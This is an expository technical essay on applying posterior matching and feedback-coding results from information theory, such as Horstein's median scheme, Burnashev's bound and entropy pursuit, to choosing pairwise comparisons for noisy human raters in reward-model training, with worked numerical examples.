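# Posterior matching as a way to choose preference questions for noisy human raters

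## What do a noisy channel and a human rater have in common?

Posterior matching is a family of methods for sending a message over an unreliable channel when the sender can see what the receiver has received so far. In the first of these methods, which Horstein published in 1963, the sender conveys a number by repeatedly telling the receiver on which side of the receiver's current median it lies. Engineers devised these methods for telecommunications, but they may also be suitable for finding out what a person values by asking questions that the person sometimes answers wrongly. In both cases, someone is trying to recover a hidden quantity from unreliable symbols that arrive one at a time, and the symbols already received can guide what comes next.

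Much of the demand for such questioning comes from training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual procedure. Developers first fit a model to a large body of text, then tune it on answers written by people. They then show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the developers train the first model to produce answers that score well. They rely on comparisons because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities like tone and politeness have no single correct response to copy.

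The comparisons are meant to reveal the rater's reward function, a rule that scores answers by how much the rater values them. A common form is a weighted sum, which multiplies each measured feature of the answer by a weight and adds the results. In practice the features come from inside the language model and number in the thousands (4,096 for LLaMA 7B, for instance), so thousands of weights must be learned from questions that each yield one yes or no.

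Each of those answers also costs money. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a human comparison at $1.30 to $1.55, based on a crowdworking bill of at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Annotation for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, cost less, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, but each pair took an annotator between ten seconds and five minutes, and the whole effort lasted about nine months.

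A language model can judge comparisons for far less money. Banerjee and colleagues produced synthetic comparisons for one to two cents each. In training for helpfulness, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data at every budget where they tried both, as judged by another language model. But language models can be poor at predicting what actual raters want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, and some of the answers drew on stored facts about them. A language model predicted 59.6% of their clear preferences correctly, while a simple model fitted to other participants' judgments predicted 72.8%. Human labels therefore still contain information that synthetic ones lack, and since they cost about a dollar each, it makes sense to choose the questions carefully.

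Raters also contradict themselves. Three days after their first session, ten of the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above chance.

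Raters are noisy partly because judging takes effort. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that raters have limited time and attention and rely on whatever is easy to check, such as fluency, length, format and a confident tone. Xing also distinguishes two kinds of comparison that look identical in the data because the votes split roughly evenly in both. A comparison can be "hard because close", when the two answers are about equally good, or "hard because hidden", when one is much better but the rater would have to investigate to find out why.

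### One unknown weight

A small example makes the mathematics manageable. Score each answer on accuracy and brevity, both from 0 to 1, and let the rater's reward function be

reward = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × brevity,

where w is an unknown number between 0 and 1. Someone with w = 0.9 cares about almost nothing except accuracy. Someone with w = 0.2 wants short answers and forgives a good many mistakes.

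Now offer two options. Option A beats option B by 1 − t in accuracy and loses to it by t in brevity. The difference in reward is

w(1 − t) − (1 − w)t = w − t,

so the rater truly prefers A exactly when w is greater than t. Suppose A scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.4 on brevity, while B scores 0.2 and 0.7. Here t is 0.3, and asking "which is better?" amounts to asking whether w exceeds 0.3. The rater need not think about w at all, or know that anyone has written it down.

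### What an answer is worth

Before the first answer, the asker (usually a program) may treat all values of w between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The posterior is the probability distribution over possible reward functions given the answers so far, which in this example is a distribution over w. To update it using Bayes' rule, the asker multiplies the current probability of each w by the chance that a rater with that w would have given the latest answer, then rescales the results so that they total one.

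To apply the rule, the asker needs a model of how raters err. In communication theory, a channel is a rule that gives the probability of each received symbol for each symbol sent. The simplest useful channel is the binary symmetric channel, which carries yes-or-no symbols and flips each independently with a fixed probability p. For a rater, p is the error probability, the chance that an answer contradicts the rater's own reward function.

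Suppose p = 0.2 and the rater picks A in a comparison with t = 0.5. A rater with w above 0.5 would pick A with probability 0.8, while one with w below 0.5 would pick it only by mistake, with probability 0.2. After rescaling, the density is 1.6 times its former value in the upper half and 0.4 times in the lower half, so the upper half now holds 80% of the probability. If the rater were asked the same question again and picked B, the two answers would cancel exactly.

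How much did the asker learn? Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p, it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 80% of the time has an entropy of 0.722 bits. For a continuous quantity like w, an integral replaces the sum. The result can be negative, which is hard to interpret, but the amount by which it decreases is still the number of bits learned.

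Information gain is the expected fall in the posterior's entropy from one answer. It also equals the entropy of the answer as the asker sees it beforehand, minus the entropy the answer would still have if the asker already knew w. The second entropy comes only from noise, and for a binary symmetric channel it is always h(p). With t = 0.5 and an even spread of belief, the asker expects A or B with equal chance, so the gain is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. With t = 0.9, the answer is easier to predict. The chance of hearing A is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, so the entropy of the answer drops to 0.827 and the gain to 0.105 bits.

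No comparison can extract more than 0.278 bits from this rater, since a yes-or-no answer never has an entropy above 1. That ceiling is the channel's capacity, the largest average number of bits that one use of the channel can convey:

C = 1 − h(p).

The asker reaches capacity with a halving comparison, in which the posterior gives each option an equal chance of being the one the rater truly prefers. Capacity is 0.531 bits at p = 0.1, 0.278 at p = 0.2 and 0.119 at p = 0.3. It is zero at p = 0.5, because the answers are then independent of w.

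Even occasional errors can greatly increase the number of answers needed. Placing w in one of 100 equal intervals takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, which a flawless rater could supply in seven answers. No method of asking can do it reliably in fewer than about 13 answers at p = 0.1, 24 at p = 0.2, or 56 at p = 0.3.

The repeated judgments give a rough estimate of how often real raters answer wrongly. If every answer is wrong independently with probability p, two answers to the same question agree with probability (1 − p)² + p². Setting that equal to the observed 0.68 gives p = 0.2. The "much better" choices give about 0.15 and the "slightly better" ones about 0.29. At those error rates, an answer to a clear-cut comparison gives about 0.38 bits and an answer to a marginal one about 0.13. These estimates are rough because they come from only ten people and 75 pairs, and the formula ignores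 that participants could also answer "about the same". The difference between easy and hard comparisons also doesn't quite fit the model, which assumes a single p.

### The rater as a channel

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) describes the basic problem of communication as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. In preference elicitation, the message is the set of reward weights, which the asker tries to reproduce.

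*Feedback Coding for Active Learning* (Canal, Bloch and Rozell, 2021) works out the correspondence for active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that a person will label. The paper splits labelling into two steps. First, a fixed function, which acts as the encoder, computes a noise-free quantity from the hidden parameters and the chosen example. Then a random step, which acts as the channel, turns that quantity into a label. In the accuracy-and-brevity example, the encoder outputs one bit, which records whether w is above the threshold t, and the rater may flip that bit by mistake.

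| Coding | Preference elicitation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Reward weights | w |
| Encoder | Chosen comparison | The threshold t |
| Channel | Rater | Flips the true preference with probability p |
| Feedback | Record of past answers | All earlier thresholds and choices |

The rater does not have to remember the record. Only the program that picks the next comparison needs it.

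*Feedback Coding for Efficient Interactive Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Canal, 2021), gives nearly the same example in a different setting. An expert labels points on a line according to which side of a hidden threshold they fall on, and each label flips with a fixed probability. The thesis also shows that choosing the questions can reduce the number of labels needed. Without noise, a learner who asks about random points needs a number of labels proportional to 1/Δ to find the threshold to within Δ, while a learner who keeps bisecting the remaining range needs a number proportional to log(1/Δ).

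A third possibility in that example is that the expert knows the threshold and also picks the points. Two labels are then enough for any level of precision, if the expert places one point on each side so that the threshold is exactly halfway between them. A transmitter is in this position because it has the message and can compute any function of it that helps the receiver. The most important difference between a transmitter and a rater is that a rater can't do this. Few people could state their w to two decimal places, and the asker sees only their reactions to options that somebody has actually produced.

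The supply of options therefore limits what the asker can learn. If the available pairs of answers only give thresholds of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, then a rater with w = 0.3 and a rater with w = 0.5 have the same true preference for every pair, so under the binary symmetric channel no number of comparisons would distinguish them. Canal and colleagues found a related obstacle when the chance of error varies with the example along a logistic curve. Under common assumptions about the prior, no example gives the channel its best input, so they use the example that comes closest.

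*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models human feedback as two channels in a row, from values to an internal judgment and from that judgment to what the person expresses, so no more information gets through than the narrower channel allows. From this Cao derives a lower bound on the learner's error that extra labels cannot reduce. The bound does not rule out learning w by repeated questioning, because the learner in Cao's model has to act on one bounded signal for each target. Here a single w stays fixed as answers accumulate, and each answer can add up to C bits.

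### Three assumptions

That reply to Cao holds only if w is fixed. The analogy assumes that the rater has one fixed, true reward function, as a transmitter has one message. Canal explicitly treats the expert's parameters as fixed during labelling and exactly known to the expert. If one rater has w = 0.3 and another has w = 0.8, their pooled answers don't come from a single w. Liu and colleagues note that the raters behind a typical dataset differ in values as well as in expertise, attention and consistency, so agreement between people is an unreliable measure of error. The two annotators in Banerjee and colleagues agreed on 80% of 50 helpfulness comparisons and 60% of 50 summarization comparisons, but we can't tell from those percentages whether the disagreements were mistakes or differences in taste.

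Errors must also be independent. Bayes' rule as applied above counts each answer as new evidence, which is right for a channel that flips symbols at random but wrong for a rater who mistakes a confident tone for accuracy, since that rater will probably repeat the mistake. Asking raters to judge the same items twice would not reveal such errors, because the two wrong answers would agree. The estimate of p = 0.2 could therefore be too low.

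The asker also has to know p, the rater's error probability, because each answer multiplies the odds on one side of the threshold by (1 − p)/p. An asker who assumes p = 0.1 multiplies them by 9, but if p is really 0.3, the right factor is about 2.3. An engineer can measure a telephone line's error probability by sending known symbols and counting the flips, but nobody has a set of comparisons for which the rater's true preference is already known.

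## How does Horstein's scheme find a number through unreliable answers?

If the rater never erred, the asker could find w by bisection. Each answer would halve the remaining range, so seven answers would place w to within 1 part in 128. Bisection can fail when the rater sometimes errs, because a single wrong answer discards the half that contains w, and the asker never searches that half again. At an error probability of 0.2, the chance that all seven answers are right is 21%.

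Horstein's scheme asks similar questions but discards nothing. The asker starts with belief spread evenly from 0 to 1 and repeats three steps:

1. Find the median of the posterior, the point with half the probability on each side.
2. Show the rater a comparison whose threshold is the median, so that the answer indicates whether w is higher or lower.
3. Multiply the density on the indicated side by 2(1 − p) and the density on the other side by 2p.

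The factors come from Bayes' rule. Each side of the median held half the probability, so the new total is (1 − p) + p = 1 and needs no rescaling. With a rater who is never wrong, the factors are 2 and 0, and the scheme becomes ordinary bisection. If the rater answers at random, both factors are 1 and the belief never changes.

Suppose p = 0.2 and w = 0.3. The first threshold is 0.5, so the rater should pick option B, but mistakenly picks A, meaning "higher". As in the earlier update for this answer, the density in the upper half becomes 1.6, and the lower half now holds 20% of the total probability. The new median m satisfies 0.2 + 1.6(m − 0.5) = 0.5, so m = 0.6875. To ask about that threshold, the asker needs an option A that wins by 0.3125 on accuracy and loses by 0.6875 on brevity. This time the rater correctly says "lower". The density becomes 2.56 between 0.5 and 0.6875 and 0.64 everywhere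 else, and the median moves to about 0.570.

| Question | Threshold | Answer | Probability that w is below 0.5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Higher (wrong) | 20% |
| 2 | 0.6875 | Lower | 32% |
| 3 | 0.570 | Lower | 51% |
| 4 | 0.488 | Lower | 80% |

After the fourth answer the median is 0.305, very close to the true value. The mistake added a couple of questions to the search, whereas in plain bisection it would have permanently ruled out the true value.

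### How fast the belief sharpens

The density at the true w shows how quickly the scheme learns. A correct answer multiplies it by 2(1 − p) and a wrong one by 2p, so its logarithm grows on average by

(1 − p) log₂(2(1 − p)) + p log₂(2p) = 1 − h(p) = C

bits per answer. At p = 0.2, a correct answer adds 0.678 bits and a wrong one takes away 1.322, for an average gain of 0.278.

After n answers the density at w is therefore around 2^(nC). Since the total probability is 1, the posterior can't be that dense over a region wider than about 2^(−nC). If the probability gathers around w, which needs a separate proof, the asker knows w to within about 2^(−nC). Finding w to one part in 128 takes 7 bits, so with C = 0.278 the asker needs about 7/0.278, or 25, answers.

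Tsiligkaridis, Sadler and Hero (2013), in *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization*, cite a proof by Jedynak and colleagues that bisecting the posterior minimises its expected entropy after any fixed number of questions. Accepting a poor question now in order to ask better ones later therefore doesn't help, at least for entropy. For the binary symmetric channel, this is because a halving comparison reaches capacity whatever the posterior looks like.

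### What confidence costs

The figure of 25 doesn't include the answers the asker needs to be confident of the result. *Achieving the Empirical Capacity Using Feedback Part I*, a 2008 paper on feedback schemes, describes a natural rule for Horstein's scheme, which is to report the smallest interval whose posterior probability exceeds 1 − ε, where ε is the acceptable risk of error. An asker who wants a width of 1/128 can keep asking questions until the reported interval is that narrow, but the number of answers then varies with luck.

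In 1976 Burnashev worked out the smallest average number that any scheme could achieve. As Berlin, Nakiboğlu and colleagues, in *A Simple Converse of Burnashev's Reliability Function*, present the result, picking one of M messages with error probability ε takes about

log₂ M / C + log₂(1/ε) / C₁

uses of the channel, and the approximation improves as M grows and ε shrinks. The constant C₁ measures how well one answer separates two rival possibilities. At p = 0.2, each answer multiplies the odds between them by 4, or 2 bits, in the right direction 80% of the time and in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The average is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 bits, and in general C₁ = (1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p).

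With M = 128 and ε = 0.05, the second term adds 3.6 answers, for a total of about 29. Cutting the risk from 5% to 0.1% would add fewer than five more. These are estimates, since the formula is exact only in the limit. No scheme with a 5% risk can average fewer than about 23 answers, according to a bound from Polyanskiy and colleagues that Yavas (2026) quotes in *Posterior Matching over Binary-Input Memoryless Symmetric Channels*.

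Berlin and colleagues explain the two terms with a scheme by Yamamoto and Itoh. The sender first communicates the message, and the receiver makes a tentative decision. The sender sees that decision through the feedback and repeats a signal that confirms or rejects it. If the receiver hears a rejection, they start again.

Confirming a decision takes more answers from a rater than from a sender. A sender can say yes or no to "is it the 39th interval?", but a comparison has a single threshold, so it separates the 39th interval only from values on one side. The asker has to check both edges, which roughly doubles the second term, to about seven answers, and brings the total to about 32.

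The obvious alternative is to keep bisecting but ask each question several times and follow the majority. At p = 0.2, keeping the total risk of error under 5% requires asking each of the seven questions 13 times, for a total of 91 answers. Stopping each vote as soon as one option leads by four reduces this to about 46 answers on average, with a total risk under 3%.

| Way of placing w to 1 part in 128 | Answers |
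|---|---|
| Bisection, flawless rater | 7 |
| Information alone, p = 0.2 | 25 |
| With 95% confidence, any yes-or-no question allowed | about 29 |
| With 95% confidence, comparisons only | about 32 |
| Bisection, each vote stopping at a lead of four | about 46 |
| Bisection, 13 votes per question | 91 |

Repeating a question soon provides little information because the asker can predict the answers. After three votes for A and none for B, the odds are 64 to 1 in favor of A, and a fourth vote provides about 0.02 bits, compared with 0.278 for a question at the new median. Repetition also depends most heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, because it asks the same question each time.

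### Working on a grid

Horstein's medians can fall anywhere, but the available pairs of answers offer only certain thresholds. Burnashev and Zigangirov devised a version that needs only a fixed set of thresholds. *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (2019) explains that the algorithm divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and at first treats each as equally likely to contain the number. It then finds the interval that contains the median and, as *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) describes, picks one of that interval's two endpoints at random as the next threshold. With 128 intervals, the asker needs comparisons for only 127 thresholds, not for every number between 0 and 1.

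The asker also updates as if the rater were slightly less reliable than they are. If the true error probability is 0.2, the asker might use 0.25. Each answer then shifts the belief a little less than Bayes' rule would with the true probability.

*Searching with Measurement Dependent Noise* (2016) credits Burnashev and Zigangirov with the first information-theoretic study of searching for a point on a continuous line. They also recognised that the search and communication problems are the same. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) reports their observation that coding with noiseless feedback is equivalent to learning a threshold from noisy yes-or-no labels, and that their discrete versions of Horstein's procedure reduce the error probability at the best possible rate. The idea of using a feedback code to choose questions therefore dates back to early work on the codes themselves.

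Naghshvar and colleagues adapted the scheme differently, to a finite list of messages. At each step they sort the messages into two groups with nearly equal total probability, and the sender indicates which group contains the true one. Once a single message holds more than half the probability, it forms its own group, so the scheme moves from searching to confirming without a separate phase. *Low Complexity Algorithms for Transmission of Short Blocks over the BSC* (2020) notes that this version attains capacity and Burnashev's optimal trade-off between speed and error. However, a sender can split the messages in any way, whereas a comparison with one unknown weight can only separate low values of that weight from high ones.

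Yavas extends the analysis to channels whose outputs vary in strength. The resulting bound on the average number of channel uses has one term for communication, one for confirmation and one for recovery when confirmation fails. A rater who can say "much better" or "slightly better" also gives answers of varying strength. The asker could still ask about the median and use a smaller p for stronger answers. This would be strictly correct only if an answer's strength didn't depend on how close w is to the threshold, and for real raters it probably does.

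### The general principle

Horstein's rule is a special case of a principle that Shayevitz and Feder (2009), in *Optimal Feedback Communication via Posterior Matching*, formulated for a large class of memoryless channels, meaning those whose noise on each symbol doesn't depend on earlier symbols. They ask what the receiver is still missing after n outputs. Their answer is any quantity U that meets two conditions:

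- U is independent of all the outputs so far, so the receiver knows nothing about it yet.
- U and those outputs together determine the message.

The next input should be a fixed function of U and should have the distribution that suits the channel best. Shayevitz and Feder satisfy all of this with one formula. In the notation of the example, it is

Xₙ₊₁ = F_X⁻¹(Fₙ(w)).

Here Fₙ(w) is the posterior probability, after n answers, that the unknown number is below its true value w, which makes it the percentile of w in the asker's current belief. In the worked example, w = 0.3 starts at the 30th percentile. The wrong answer lowers it to the 12th, and the three correct ones raise it to the 19th, the 31st and the 49th.

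The percentile is a good choice of U because it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 whatever the past answers were, so the asker, who sees only those answers, can't guess it. But anyone who knew both the percentile and the posterior could work out w.

The outer function, F_X⁻¹, converts this uniformly distributed percentile to the ideal input distribution for the channel. For a binary symmetric channel, that distribution gives 0 and 1 equal probability, so the function splits the percentile at one half. The sender therefore follows Horstein's rule, transmitting 1 if w is at or above the median and 0 if it is below.

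This special case suits a human rater unusually well, because the asker can find the median and build the comparison without the rater's help. Canal makes a related point about telecommunications, where the receiver can send back just the median instead of the full history of outputs.

### Ratings instead of choices

For a channel that carries numbers and adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, the same formula gives a scheme that Schalkwijk and Kailath published in 1966. If SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power, the sender transmits

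Xₙ₊₁ = √(1 + SNR) × (Xₙ − SNR/(1 + SNR) × Yₙ),

where Yₙ is the last number received. The term that the sender subtracts is the receiver's best estimate of Xₙ, so the bracket holds the error in that estimate. The square root enlarges the error until it uses the full permitted power again. The scheme reaches the channel's capacity of ½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits per use, and Shayevitz and Feder note that its error probability falls double-exponentially, far faster than is possible without feedback.

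The equivalent in preference elicitation is a numeric rating, such as a score for how much better A is than B. Suppose the noise in each rating is as large as the asker's initial uncertainty, so that SNR = 1. The scheme then gains half a bit per rating and needs 14 ratings to reduce the uncertainty 128-fold. If the rater instead rated the same comparison repeatedly and the asker averaged the results, the same reduction would take 16,383 ratings.

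Almost all of that advantage comes from enlarging the error, which is hard to do with a rater. The asker can handle the subtraction by setting the threshold t to the current estimate of w, since the difference in reward is then w − t. To enlarge that difference k times, the options must be k times as far apart in both accuracy and brevity. But neither gap can exceed 1, so k cannot exceed 2. As the estimate improves, w − t becomes small relative to the noise, and later ratings provide less and less information.

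The formula also depends on the noise being Gaussian. Shayevitz and Feder point out that with other kinds of noise, the error in a linear estimate is uncorrelated with past outputs but not independent of them, and the scheme can fall short of capacity.

Horstein's rule avoids the problem of enlargement only because a binary symmetric channel has the same error probability p no matter how close w is to the threshold, which is a strong assumption to make about a person.

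### Why C bits per answer do not guarantee success

Any scheme that obeys the posterior matching principle conveys C bits with each use of a binary symmetric channel. Shayevitz and Feder caution that this alone doesn't prove the receiver ever learns the message. Their counterexample is a scheme that sends each binary digit of the message once, in order, and ignores the feedback.

For w, this would mean asking first whether it is in the upper half of the range, then whether it is in the upper part of that half, and so on. The digits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each answer yields the full 0.278 bits. After 25 answers the asker has gained 7 bits, yet the first digit still has a 20% chance of being wrong, and no later question will correct it. The density at the true w grows at C bits per answer, as in Horstein's scheme, but many other values scattered across the whole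 range have densities just as high.

A proof therefore has to show that the probability gathers around w. Horstein's analysis was intuitive, and information theorists widely regard it as non-rigorous. Later work established the result only for special values of p at which the medians behave regularly. One such value is about 0.191, where two correct answers exactly cancel a wrong one and the median returns to where it was. At 0.2 they almost cancel it, so the median in the worked example came back to 0.488 after three answers. For other values of p, the result remained a conjecture until Shayevitz and Feder proved it, 46 years after Horstein's paper.

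They first show that any fixed interval around w, however narrow, eventually contains nearly all of the probability. Each answer changes the posterior's cumulative distribution, on average bringing it closer to a single step at w. This guarantees that the asker eventually finds w but does not establish how quickly.

The argument for the scheme's speed again uses the density at w, which is about 2^(nC) by a law of large numbers. If the asker can't yet distinguish some false value from w, the two must have had nearly the same percentile throughout, so they have nearly the same density. Because the total probability is 1, density that high can extend only about 2^(−nC) from w. The rigorous version shows that, for any rate R below capacity, an interval of width about 2^(−nR) around w will hold more than a fixed share of the probability at some point during the n answers. The earlier result then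 completes the proof.

The proof is long, partly because of fixed points. On some channels, a value's percentile can stay the same whatever the output, and the basic scheme then fails. Shayevitz and Feder (2015), in *A Simple Proof for the Optimality of Randomized Posterior Matching*, remove this problem with an idea from Li and El Gamal. After each use of the channel, the sender and receiver add the same random number to the percentile, wrapping around from 1 to 0, so that no value can stay fixed.

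To decode, the receiver takes an interval that contains the final percentile with probability 1 − ε and undoes the steps from last to first, which turns the interval into a range for the message. Once the interval is small, each undone step shrinks it by about C bits on average for the binary symmetric channel. The logarithm of its length is then a random walk with a steady drift, and the rest of the proof shows that the walk spends little time where the interval is still large.

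The randomised scheme is easier to analyse but doesn't work for the accuracy-and-brevity comparisons. Because of the wraparound, its questions would usually have to be about whether w lies between two values, but a choice between two options can only show whether w is above or below a single value.

### Which halving question is best?

The digit questions gain as much information as Horstein's but leave the asker with a much worse estimate. Xu (2026), in *Optimal Feedback Communication with Information Maximization and Distortion Minimization*, explains that a scheme maximises information if each input is determined by the message and the past outputs, is independent of those outputs, and has the distribution that achieves capacity. The digit scheme meets all three conditions, so maximising information does not require posterior matching.

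Xu then also requires each answer to leave the expected squared error of the estimate as small as possible. For binary symmetric channels and others with a similar symmetry, only posterior matching and relabelled versions of it meet this requirement. The result applies to one answer at a time and compares only schemes that maximise information, so it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible error after a long series of questions.

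Two questions can gain the same information but differ in how much they improve the estimate. If belief is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and p = 0.2, asking whether w is above 0.5 gains 0.278 bits, and so does asking whether it is between 0.25 and 0.75, because each question splits the probability in half. The first question moves the best estimate to 0.65 or 0.35 and cuts the expected squared error by 27%, from 0.083 to 0.061. The second leaves the best estimate at 0.5 whichever answer the rater gives, and the expected squared error stays at 0.083.

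When only one weight is unknown, the asker can't make this mistake, because every comparison has a single threshold and only a threshold at the median halves the posterior. If several weights are unknown, many comparisons halve it, and the asker has to choose among them.

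## How can comparisons do the same for a reward function with several weights?

When several weights are unknown, the posterior has no single median, but every comparison still splits it in two. The weights form a list θ = (θ₁, …, θₖ), and an answer's feature scores form a list x. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, or the dot product θ·x. A comparison depends only on the difference between the two answers' feature scores, d = x_A − x_B, because the rater truly prefers A exactly when θ·d is positive.

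Every possible θ is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The points where θ·d = 0 form a plane through the origin at right angles to d (a line if there are two weights, a hyperplane if there are more than three). A rater truly prefers A if their weights lie on one side of the plane and B if they lie on the other. The asker chooses the plane by choosing the options, and the rater's answer indicates which side θ is on, though the answer may be wrong.

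The accuracy-and-brevity example is the case where θ = (w, 1 − w) and d = (1 − t, −t), which gives θ·d = w − t. The counterpart of Horstein's median is a plane with half of the posterior probability on each side.

### How much a cut can reveal

*Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) works out what such cuts can achieve. Its results cover questions with any number of options, but pairs are enough to show the argument.

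They assume that θ and the options together determine the true preference, and that the answer depends on θ only through that preference, whatever the rater's earlier answers. They also assume that a rater who truly prefers A answers with different probabilities than one who truly prefers B, since otherwise the answers would carry no information about the preference. A binary symmetric channel satisfies these assumptions unless p = 0.5. A rater who errs more often when the options are close in value violates them, because the answer also depends on how far θ is from the plane.

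Let q be the posterior probability on A's side of the plane. The asker expects to hear "A" with probability

s = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p.

If the rater picks A, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by (1 − p)/s on A's side and by p/s on B's side. With q = ½, these factors become Horstein's 2(1 − p) and 2p. All the points on one side get the same factor, so the answer changes each side's total probability but not how that probability is distributed within the side.

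Pallone and colleagues prove that, as with a single weight, the information gain is the entropy of the answer minus the part that comes from noise:

h(s) − h(p).

This formula depends on the posterior only through q, so for a given q, the posterior's shape, the number of weights and the history of answers make no difference. Halving comparisons (q = ½) are still the only ones that gain the full capacity of C bits.

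### Eight possible raters

Suppose the reward is

accuracy + a × brevity + b × politeness + c × originality,

where each of a, b and c is either 0.5 or 1.5. That makes eight possible weight vectors, and the asker initially considers them equally likely. The error probability is 0.2. In each of these comparisons, option A is less accurate than option B but better in other ways:

| A's advantage | A's loss in accuracy | Who truly prefers A | Split | Gain in bits |
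|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 in brevity | 0.4 | Raters with a = 1.5 | 4/4 | 0.278 |
| 0.2 in each of the other three features | 0.6 | Raters with at least two high weights | 4/4 | 0.278 |
| 0.2 in brevity and in politeness | 0.5 | Raters with a = b = 1.5 | 6/2 | 0.212 |
| 0.2 in each of the other three features | 0.8 | Raters with three high weights | 7/1 | 0.127 |

In the 6/2 case, for instance, the asker expects to hear "A" with probability 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. The answer's entropy is 0.934 bits, of which 0.722 comes from noise.

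If the asker begins with the brevity question and the rater picks A, each of the four vectors with a = 1.5 rises from 12.5% to 20%, and each of the others falls to 5%. Asking about brevity again would now split the posterior 80/20. But a similar question about politeness still splits it evenly, so asking that gains another 0.278 bits.

### Why looking ahead does not help

A greedy asker always picks the question with the largest immediate gain. For a single weight, this means bisecting the posterior, which was already the best strategy for reducing entropy. Pallone and colleagues prove that the greedy strategy is also best for any number of weights, provided that a comparison that halves the posterior is always available. Each answer has an expected gain of at most C bits, so no strategy can have an expected gain of more than K × C bits from K answers. Halving the posterior every time achieves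 exactly that. The eight raters represent 3 bits of uncertainty, so no strategy can reliably identify the right one in fewer than about 11 answers.

Pallone and colleagues call the greedy rule entropy pursuit and describe it as optimal over any number of questions. A case with a single weight shows why the condition about availability matters. Suppose w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the rater never errs, and the available pairs offer only thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. With two questions to ask, the greedy asker starts at 0.5. If the answer is "lower", a question at either of the other thresholds adds no information. The two questions gain 1.49 bits on average. An asker who starts at 0.6 learns slightly less from the first answer but always has a useful second question, and gains 1.76 bits on average.

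### Finding a comparison that halves

If the asker can design the options, some comparison always splits the posterior in half. If the plane for a direction d puts, say, 70% of the posterior on A's side, swapping the options reverses d and puts 30% there. As d turns gradually to point the opposite way, the share on A's side goes from 70% to 30%. If the posterior is a smooth density, the share changes without jumps, so it must equal 50% at some direction along the way. To build the question, the asker takes any option whose features can all vary a little and makes a second option by shifting those features a short distance along that direction.

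For some products this is realistic. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) mentions drinks, whose ingredients a maker can mix in nearly any ratio, and the composite faces that police use to identify suspects. It is harder with written answers, where making the text more polite may also make it longer.

The first comparison needs no design if the prior is symmetric about the origin, such as a bell-shaped prior centered on zero. Every plane through the origin then divides the probability equally, so any first comparison gains C bits. This result requires the rater's errors to be symmetric. If the rater leaned towards whichever option came first, the best split might not be 50/50, and no comparison could produce any other split from such a prior.

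With a finite pool of options, the asker usually has to accept an uneven split. Pallone and colleagues bound the resulting loss. For pairs and a binary symmetric channel, the gain falls short of C by at least

1.44 × (1 − 2p)² × (q − ½)² / (1 − p)

bits and at most the same expression with p in place of 1 − p in the denominator. At p = 0.2, the shortfall is between 0.65 and 2.60 times (q − ½)². For the 6/2 comparison this gives a range of 0.041 to 0.162 bits, and the true figure is 0.066. For the 7/1 comparison the upper limit exceeds C itself and is useless.

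Because the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from an even split, a comparison that is half as far from even loses only about a quarter as much. At p = 0.2, a 60/40 split gains 4% less than a 50/50 one. An asker with a limited pool can therefore use a comparison that splits nearly evenly instead of searching for a perfect one.

Pallone and colleagues tested their method on 13,108 physics papers, which form about 86 million pairs. To keep the search small, they drew 15 papers at random before each question and considered only the 105 pairs among them. In these simulations, entropy still fell steadily and at a rate reasonably close to the best possible.

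### Many cuts halve the posterior

The asker also has to choose among the halving comparisons. There are 35 ways to divide the eight raters into two groups of four, but comparisons can produce only seven. Three of these divide the raters by a single weight. The other four divide them by a majority of the weights, as the second comparison in the table does, or by a similar majority with some of the preferences reversed.

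Each of the seven questions gains 0.278 bits, but they don't improve the estimate equally. Before any question is asked, the expected squared error summed over a, b and c is 0.75. The single-weight question about brevity lowers it to 0.66 by improving only the estimate of a. The majority question improves the estimates of all three weights but lowers the total only to about 0.68.

When θ has three or more weights, infinitely many planes through the origin halve a continuous posterior. If the posterior is bell-shaped, any plane containing the line from the origin through its middle halves it, so the asker can rotate the plane around that line. The asker gains the same information at every angle, but each angle narrows the posterior in a different direction.

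The choice among halving cuts matters most when the posterior is long and thin. Suppose its variance is 9 in one direction and 1 in another, for a total of 10. At p = 0.2, a halving cut across the long direction reduces the total to about 7.9, while one across the short direction reduces it only to 9.8. Canal, Massimino and colleagues therefore propose choosing the halving cut perpendicular to the direction in which the posterior is most spread out. Their setting is slightly different because they place users and items in the same space and assume that a user prefers the nearer item, so the cutting plane lies midway between the two items and need not pass through the origin. They also assume that users err more on close comparisons, which tends to make a cut across the long direction more informative as well. With a constant error probability, that cut is no more informative than any other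 halving cut, so the asker needs the variance as a separate tie-breaker.

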